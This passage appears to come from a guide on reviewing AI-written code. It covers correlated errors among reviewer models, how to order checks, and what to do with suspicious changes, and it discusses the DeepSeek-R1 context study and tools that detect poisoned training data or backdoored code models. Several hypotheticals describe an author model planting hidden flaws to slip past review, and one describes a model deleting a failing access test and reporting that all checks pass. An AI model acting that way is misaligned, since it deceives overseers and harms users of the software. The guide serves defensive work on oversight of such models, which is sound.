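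*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public ranking, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. Averaged over all pairs of models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%.

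After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

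Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The effective number of independent judges among n judges with an average correlation of ρ is

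n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives about 1.4 for these three. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07.

This low correlation doesn't make every small model a good partner. A judge that guesses also makes errors that don't correlate with anyone else's, and the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, when guessing would give half. Still, a strong reviewer that catches 50% of flaws and a weaker one that catches 30% would together catch 63% at a correlation of 0.07, slightly more than the 61% for two strong reviewers at 0.56. This calculation assumes that the correlations measured for judging answers also hold for finding flaws, which nobody has shown.

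There is less evidence from code and related material. *QuiLL* (2025) found that different models largely recognised the same real vulnerabilities, and that for some vulnerabilities no model gave correct reasoning. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85, or 57%, but would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

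Two fresh sessions of Claude found only 43%, so adding GPT-5.4 was clearly better than running Claude again. But it was not significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice, so GPT-5.4 may have been the stronger reviewer. On the code alone, though, Claude had the best balance of precision and detection rate. The experiment has other weaknesses. A program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches by hand, and the 57% comes from one of the better pairs of runs.

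Checking whether models agree can't reveal a mistake they all make. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions, or 4 excluding doubtful cases. In each of those 4, the models went wrong for the same reason.

A reviewer from another model family is therefore worth having, but a team shouldn't combine the two reviewers' detection rates as if they were independent. The team can seed its own flaws and count how many both reviewers miss. If each misses 20 of 40, both would miss about 10 if their misses were independent. If both miss 16, the second reviewer adds little, and a different kind of check may help more than a third model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues similarly for checking code against a written specification, because reviewers and test generators from one model family tend to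 repeat the errors of the model that wrote the code.

### Agents that work together or alone

How reviewers search also affects what they find. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents had the same instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents of the same model, each assigned part of the code.

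With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 vulnerabilities were on both lists. With Claude Opus 4.8, the coordinated agents found 41, and the forum post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports an overlap of 3.

These results probably overstate the benefit of coordination, because about half of the 266 finds were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Inside those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per find. The different search areas also explain part of the small overlap. But the coordinated agents missed 9 of the independent agents' 21 finds despite using four times as many tokens. A team could therefore give every changed function to an independent reviewer and occasionally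 let a coordinated group search the whole repository.

The same article gives a reason to keep reviewers apart at first. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each agent knew some facts that the others didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Reviewers should record their findings before reading anyone else's, and a majority shouldn't be able to overrule one reviewer's specific alarm.

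Running the same model several times can also help. PentesterLab describes a test in which the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs uncovered substantially more vulnerabilities for most models, but also produced more findings to verify.

### The order of the checks

If a failed check stops a change, cheap checks should usually come first. Suppose that check 1 costs c₁ and stops a share q₁ of changes, and check 2 costs c₂ and stops a share q₂. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average. The opposite order costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. Check 1 should come first if

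c₁ / q₁ < c₂ / q₂.

Tests that cost $0.10 and stop 5% of changes cost $2 for each change they stop. A $20 review that stops 10% costs $200 for each, so the tests go first. For most teams this gives roughly the following order:

| Check | Rough cost per change |
|---|---|
| Which files changed, edits to tests and build files, new packages | seconds |
| Scanner with the team's own rules | seconds to minutes |
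| Specification tests and comparison with the previous version | minutes |
| Fuzzing | ten minutes of machine time |
| Reviewer models | up to about 20 minutes and $25 |
| A person | 7 to 40 minutes |

The order of the checks affects the cost but not which flaws get through, as long as a change that passes the early checks still goes through the later ones. At $20 each, AI reviews of 10,000 changes would cost $200,000. A team that can't afford this can give every change a single cheap reading, then save the full review for changes that raise an alarm, changes to sensitive functions and a random sample of the rest. Any repaired change has to go through all the checks again from the start.

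Each check should pass only its alarms to the next one, not its findings that code is safe. *Trusting the Tool* gave models pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions along with notes from a static analysis tool, some of them false. A false note that a missing safety check was present lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing safety check and found it. Verifying each note in a separate request recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not significant. Withholding a clean scan result from the reviewer is simpler than adding this verification step.

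### Where experts should spend their time

Let p be the chance that a change is flawed, D the damage the flaw would do and t the minutes a person needs to read the change. If readers are equally likely to notice a flaw in any of the changes, they should start with the highest value of

p × D / t.

The earlier example gives some values for p. A change whose alarm survives both stages is flawed 33% of the time, and a change with no alarm from the first check about 0.04% of the time. The other figures here are invented:

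| Change | p | D | t | p × D / t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print route with a high suspicion score | 20% | $50,000 | 20 | $500 |
| Login, no alarm | 0.04% | $2,000,000 | 40 | $20 |
| Date format, alarm survives both stages | 33% | $300 | 10 | $10 |
| Button colour, no alarm | 0.04% | $100 | 5 | under $0.01 |

An unflagged change to login code therefore deserves attention before a flagged change to date formatting, but a queue sorted only by suspicion would put the date formatting change first.

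The ranking's weak point is p, which may be much too low if the author model is hiding a flaw. Sensitive functions and randomly chosen changes therefore need a fixed share of the experts' time, whatever their p. No study shows the best split, but a reasonable start would be to spend half the time on changes picked by the ranking, 40% on sensitive functions and 10% on randomly chosen changes.

### What to do with a suspicious change

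If a reviewer has proved that a change breaks one of the team's rules, nobody should merge it as it stands. The decision is harder when reviewers still suspect a change but have no proof. Merging such a change has an expected cost of p × D, where p is the probability of a flaw and D is the damage it would do. If p is 3% and D is $100,000, the expected cost is $3,000, far more than the cost of another hour of an expert's time. In these cases, the team has four main options.

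Rejecting the change is the safest option for the program, and the delay does little harm if the feature isn't urgent. But the team loses the work, and if the same author model tries again, it gets another chance to slip a flaw past the checks.

A trusted model can rewrite the change from the requirements. It should not see the suspect code, because a model that edits the old version may keep the flaw. This option suits small, well-specified changes, but a weaker model can introduce new mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and correct each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Claude's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed hidden tests from 72% to 90%. GPT-5.5's corrections lowered the share for Claude's solutions from 91% to 83%, because they broke 13 working solutions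 and repaired only 3. Neither model could run the code while reviewing, so a trusted model that can run tests may do better. Writing and reviewing a solution cost less than $0.50, so the main expense of a rewrite is checking the new version.

Escalating means giving the change to somebody with more knowledge or authority, such as the person who designed the permission system. This is the best choice when the damage could be large and reviewers are unsure what the program should do. It is slow, and it works only if the expert gets the alarm, the evidence and enough time.

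Merging with restricted permissions limits what a hidden flaw could do. The team could open the print route only to test accounts, or give it a database account that can read only the logged-in customer's invoices. The restriction has to come from code or settings that the author model can't change. This option makes sense for an urgent change with a small remaining doubt, and it needs a deadline for a final decision. It doesn't suit changes to the login or permission checks, because the restrictions depend on them.

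### One change from start to finish

Suppose that the author model adds the print route with flaw B to the invoice service. The team hasn't yet written a scanner rule about ownership, and its ownership test uses a list of routes that somebody typed by hand, so it doesn't cover the new one. The costs are rough assumptions, with a person's time at $100 an hour:

| Stage | Result | Cost | Decision |
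|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | the change gives access to invoices | under $0.01 | mark as sensitive, a person must read it |
| Scanner | no alarm from the standard rules | under $0.01 | continue |
| Specification tests | all pass | $0.10 | continue |
| Comparison with the old version | old routes unchanged, nothing to compare the new one with | $0.10 | continue |
| Fuzzing, ten minutes | no unusual system calls | $0.10 | continue |
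| Strong reviewer model | suspicion 2 of 10, "probably for staff" | $20 | continue |
| Trusted model | suspicion 6 of 10, the ordinary route checks the owner | $1 | ask for a demonstration |
| Demonstration | Ben downloads Anna's invoice on the test copy | $1 | do not merge |
| Person, 10 minutes | confirms that this breaks the ownership rule | $17 | have a trusted model rewrite it |
| Rewrite and all checks again | no alarm, and Ben's request fails | $23 | continue |
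| Person, 30 minutes | reads the new version | $50 | merge |

The whole sequence costs about $112, including $67 for people's time. Averaging the two suspicion scores would have given 4, and the team might have let the change through.

Before merging, the team should change the ownership test to read its routes from the running service and add the missing scanner rule. With that rule, the scanner could have stopped this change for less than a cent. The team should also keep the original version, which it may need for an investigation.

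### Signs that the process is failing

A team can follow most of these signs with figures that its tools already record:

- People ignore alarms. Many alarms stay unopened, or one person closes dozens with the same comment. The team should reduce the number of false alarms or give somebody time to read them.
- Approvals arrive within seconds, the rubber-stamping that Monperrus warns of. Nobody can read 160 lines in 20 seconds, so the team should compare approval times with the size of the changes.
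- Somebody raises a threshold to clear a queue. If the first check's 206 alarms fall to 60 and its true alarms from 6 to 3, precision rises from 3% to 5%, and the report looks better although the check now catches half as many flaws. A threshold should change only after a test on seeded flaws.
- A filter discards findings without keeping them. Kwon describes a code-review tool in production use whose filter removes comments without a list, count or log, even though its own instructions warn that deleting a correct comment destroys a real finding.
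- Exceptions become permanent. Restricted changes pass their end dates, or the list of files that skip a check keeps growing.
- Seeded flaws get through more often while the number of alarms stays the same. The checks still produce work, but they no longer find the flaws that the team introduced them to find.

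## After a flaw is found: accident or intent, and what else to search

Whether a flaw was accidental or planted affects what the team does after fixing it. If the model left out an ownership check by mistake, the team can search for the same mistake elsewhere and keep using the model. If somebody trained the model to write insecure code, or the model is hiding flaws to serve its own goals, the team has reason to doubt everything the model has written, including code that looks nothing like the flaw they found.

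### Why one flaw rarely shows intent

Suppose an honest model leaves out the ownership check in 5% of routes like the print route, and a model that is planting flaws leaves it out in 50%. Finding flaw B then makes the odds of planting ten times higher, but if they started at 1 to 10,000, they are still only 1 to 1,000. These figures are invented, but planting remains the less likely explanation whenever it is rare and the mistake is common. Flaw A, the fixed password, raises the odds more, because an honest model has few reasons to put a master password in a login.

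Repetition alone is weak evidence of intent, because models also repeat honest mistakes. A model that omits ownership checks in every project is probably doing so by accident. The omission is more suspicious if the model reliably includes the check in most programs but leaves it out for one customer or one country. That pattern can also have an innocent cause, but investigators can test for it.

Investigators can also compare the code with what the model reported about it. The model might have said that the print route checks the owner when it doesn't. Models make such false claims by accident too, so the session log is better evidence of intent. If the log shows that the model ran a test in which Ben got Anna's invoice, and that it then deleted the test and reported that all access checks worked, a forgotten line of code would not explain its actions.

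### Repeating the task with and without the context

If investigators suspect that a context causes the flaw, they can run an experiment:

1. Write down the suspected context and what counts as a flaw before generating any code.
2. Recreate the original request, with the same model version, settings, instructions and files.
3. Prepare one version with the suspected context and one without it. Add a control version that has neutral words in the same place, such as another customer's name.
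4. Generate several hundred programs from each version, each in a fresh session. Mix the order, so that a change on the provider's side doesn't affect only one version.
5. Score the programs without knowing which version produced them. For flaw B, a test can request somebody else's invoice. Count refusals and programs that don't run separately.

The control version is needed because almost any change to a request can affect the security of the code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing a single character could turn a model's code from secure to vulnerable. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that flaws become more common as requests become less clear, complete and consistent.

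Suppose that 100 of 500 programs are flawed without the context and 140 of 500 with it. The rates are p₁ = 20% and p₂ = 28%, and the combined rate p is 240 / 1,000, or 24%. The test statistic is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.08 / 0.027 ≈ 3.0.

If the context made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000. The 95% interval for the true difference is about 3 to 13 percentage points. With only 50 programs in each group and the same rates, z would be 0.9, too small to distinguish the gap from chance.

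The result is weaker evidence if investigators tried many contexts and reported the most striking one. With 120 contexts that have no effect, the chance that at least one reaches this value of z is about 31%. One correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of contexts. A z of 3.0 then still passes if investigators tried up to 16 contexts, but with 120 they would need about 3.5. They can also use the first round only to choose a context, then test that context in one new comparison on fresh programs.

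The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. That is reasonable for 500 fresh sessions on one task, but the result then applies only to that task. Ten runs on each of 50 tasks give a broader result, but investigators should then compare the two versions task by task, since a few unusual tasks could account for the whole difference. Even a large z shows only that the context changes the flaw rate, not why it does.

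### The DeepSeek-R1 study

The US security company CrowdStrike ran a large experiment of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and sent each combination to the model five times (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). They used the downloadable model, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

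R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the request contained none of these descriptions, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when the request mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned there.

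The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. If each of the two rates comes from 250 programs (50 tasks, five runs each), their difference has a z-score of about 2.2. Even if no description had any effect, 120 comparisons would produce three or four differences of that size by chance. CrowdStrike calls several differences statistically significant, but doesn't name the test or mention any correction for the number of descriptions.

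The overall pattern is harder to dismiss as chance, because random variation should not favour politically sensitive words. The published list of phrases suggests that each place or group appeared in 12 of the 121 descriptions, which would be 3,000 runs. Comparing all the runs that mentioned Tibet with similar runs that mentioned no place or group would be a much stronger test, but CrowdStrike did not publish those totals.

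The measurements have other weaknesses. An AI judge scored the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 samples that a person also scored. R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, so the programs it did write may come from a different mix of tasks. Before some refusals, its reasoning included a detailed plan for the task, so investigators can't rely on a model's visible reasoning to explain its output.

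R1 claimed that one program it wrote for the Tibetan financial institution followed "PayPal's best practices", but the code contained hard-coded secrets and wasn't valid PHP. This looks more like poor work than skilled sabotage, since a programmer would quickly notice code that doesn't run.

Several explanations could fit the results, and further tests could help to separate them:

| Explanation | What further tests should show if it is right |
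|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage certain groups | working code with exploitable flaws, mainly for groups that the Chinese government opposes |
| Training on political values gave some words bad associations | worse code for other disliked groups, and worse answers on tasks unrelated to security |
| Code from some regions in the training data was poorer | worse code for places with little good public code, whatever their politics |
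| The model is sensitive to any change in wording | similar changes with neutral words |

CrowdStrike considers the first explanation unlikely and prefers the second, an example of emergent misalignment, in which training for one purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions deliberate sabotage and poorer training code as possible explanations. The think tank FDD (2025) was more suspicious and linked the findings to a growing threat of Chinese influence and espionage.

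Earlier results from the same company fit the second explanation fairly well. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* reports that about 23% of answers were flawed normally, and more than 42% when the code was for the terrorist group Islamic State. Most training text about that group is presumably hostile, whatever country it comes from. But China bans the group too, so these results don't rule out sabotage.

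The study therefore suggests that context affected R1's code, but it doesn't establish intent. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on R1's answers, so a reviewer model trained on the author model's output may share its biases.

### Searching for siblings of the flaw

A sibling is another flaw with the same form or the same cause. The search for siblings should start with all the code the same model wrote, which is much easier to find if the repository records the model and version behind each change. The team writes a query that matches the flaw and runs it over all of that code. For flaw B, the custom ownership rule already does this for invoices, and a broader version could cover every route that returns customer data. The team should search for code that resembles the flaw in wording and for code that behaves the same way, as Microsoft did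 with CodeQL after the SolarWinds attack.

The team can test the query on the 140 flawed programs from the repeated-generation experiment, which show some of the forms the flaw takes in this model's code. If the query matches only 98 of them, it detects 70% of these examples and needs to be widened.

A query can still miss disguised versions of the same flaw. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL on training files that contained one type of planted flaw in eight different forms. CodeQL missed between 47% and 100% of the files, depending on the form. A reviewer model given a plain description of the flaw should therefore also check the same code.

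Newer reviewer models are worth trying on code that an older one has passed. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 300 flawed samples that GPT-4 had disguised, half to evade static analysis and half to evade GPT-4 itself. Without a hint, GPT-4 recognised 36% of the first half and 12% of the second, while GPT-5 mini recognised about 95% of both. When the request named the flaw, GPT-5 mini found at least 98%. All the samples were flawed, so the test didn't measure how often the models would flag sound code.

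The team also has to find out why its checks missed the flaw and inspect other code they could have missed for the same reason. If the ownership test skipped the print route because someone typed the list of routes by hand and left it out, the team should test every other route missing from that list, including routes written by people. If a reviewer model passed the flaw because of an excuse in a code comment, the team can repeat its reviews with the comments removed, starting with the code for logins, permissions and payments.

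### Tracing bad code to the training data

A company that fine-tuned its own model (trained an existing model further on chosen examples) can search those examples for the source of a flaw. Customers of a commercial model usually can't, because they don't have the training data. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for this purpose. It needs only the training files, the request and the bad code that the model produced, and it works in three stages:

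1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a structured summary of the flaw. It covers the type of flaw, its general form, other ways to write it and the dangerous lines themselves.
2. A second program, an encoder, turns the dangerous lines and every function in the training files into lists of numbers. CodeTracer compares them and keeps the 500 files that contain the most similar functions.
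3. The language model compares each of these files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In the second stage, a file's score is that of its best-matching function. If c is the bad code, d₁ to dₙ are the functions in a file and f is the encoder, the score is

score = max over i of cos(f(c), f(dᵢ)).

The cosine is close to 1 for similar code. Taking the maximum keeps a lot of harmless code elsewhere in the file from hiding one bad function.

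CodeTracer missed, on average, at most 3% of the poisoned files in each of 24 combinations of eight attacks and three unsafe patterns. The attacks worked in 17% to 89% of attempts before the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had identified, and in at most 3% afterward. Tracing one piece of bad code took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

The researchers collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but a standard search covered only 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack). A larger test with 8 million clean files gave similar results. CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per search. In searches with 20 poisoned files, most of the flagged files were therefore clean, so a person has to check them.

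The three patterns were displaying web pages in an unsafe way, switching off certificate checks, and opening a service to every network connection on a machine. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three are common in ordinary code, so the false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files included similar examples. CodeTracer might do worse on flaw B because a missing ownership check, unlike these patterns, leaves no recognisable line to search for.

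Finding the same flaw in a training file doesn't prove intent either, because public code contains many accidental examples of it. The file's history may be better evidence, for example if one new account uploaded all the matching files within a few days.

### Looking for poisoned samples without an example

CodeTracer starts with a known piece of bad code. Without one, the search is much harder, especially if the poisoned samples contain no trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code in a training set with insecure code that did the same job, left the task descriptions unchanged, and then trained three small models on this data.

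Two of the detection methods used the trained model's internal values. One looks for unusual samples, and the other sorts samples into two groups in the hope that one will contain the poisoned ones. Neither worked well, because there was no trigger to set the poisoned samples apart. Even at 20% poisoning, their best F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.40. Semgrep did better, but at 5% poisoning it found only 35 of 60 poisoned samples and raised 80 false alarms. The models were old and the data set had only about 1,200 samples, so these figures may not apply to current models.

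### Scanning a model from the outside

A team without the training data can test the model itself. CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues built, only needs to send the model requests and read its answers. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the bad code once it has produced the first token, even without the trigger.

The tester chooses a type of flaw and collects 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would normally complete securely. CodeScan adds one possible next token to all 20, has the model continue each one, and replaces details such as variable names with placeholders. It then compares the structure of the results line by line. If 14 of the 20 continuations share a structure and the next largest group has three, CodeScan keeps the shared structure and continues. GPT-5 mini then judges whether the repeated code contains the chosen flaw. If it doesn't, CodeScan tries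 another token.

In the main test, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models. Judging by its precision figures, it recovered the right code from 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models (7.4%). A scan took just under an hour on average. With six larger poisoned models tested separately, the total was 117 models, clean and poisoned.

These results apply only to flaws that the tester thinks of beforehand. The main test used the same three unsafe patterns as CodeTracer, and a smaller test covered two more types of flaw. When the researchers taught one model three forms of the same flaw, CodeScan found only two. A clean scan also doesn't rule out flaws that consist of missing code, because the method looks for code that keeps reappearing. A positive scan is evidence of poisoning, but it doesn't identify who did it, and the company that released the model may not have known.

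### Containing the damage

Containment should begin as soon as someone confirms the flaw, without waiting to find out whether it was deliberate. The steps here come from ordinary engineering practice.

Before changing anything, the team should copy the evidence somewhere the author model can't write to. This takes minutes, and some logs disappear when a server restarts. The copy should include the full requests, the model's name, version and settings, the session logs, every version of the change, the results of all checks and the finished program from the live server.

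The team then reverts to the last version without the flaw. If later work depends on the flawed change, switching off the affected route may be quicker. The model that wrote the change shouldn't write the repair.

Once the flawed code is offline, the team should replace every password, key and access token that the code or the author model's session could have exposed. Doing this earlier could expose the new secrets the same way. With flaw A, the team should also log out all customers, because an intruder's session could keep working after the fixed password is gone.

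The team can check the saved server logs to see whether anyone used the flaw. For flaw B, it can look for print requests from customers who didn't own the invoice, then inform the owners. For flaw C, it can count the customers who made a 101st download. It should also run the repeated-generation experiment soon, because the provider may change or retire the model version, and then nobody could recreate the original request.
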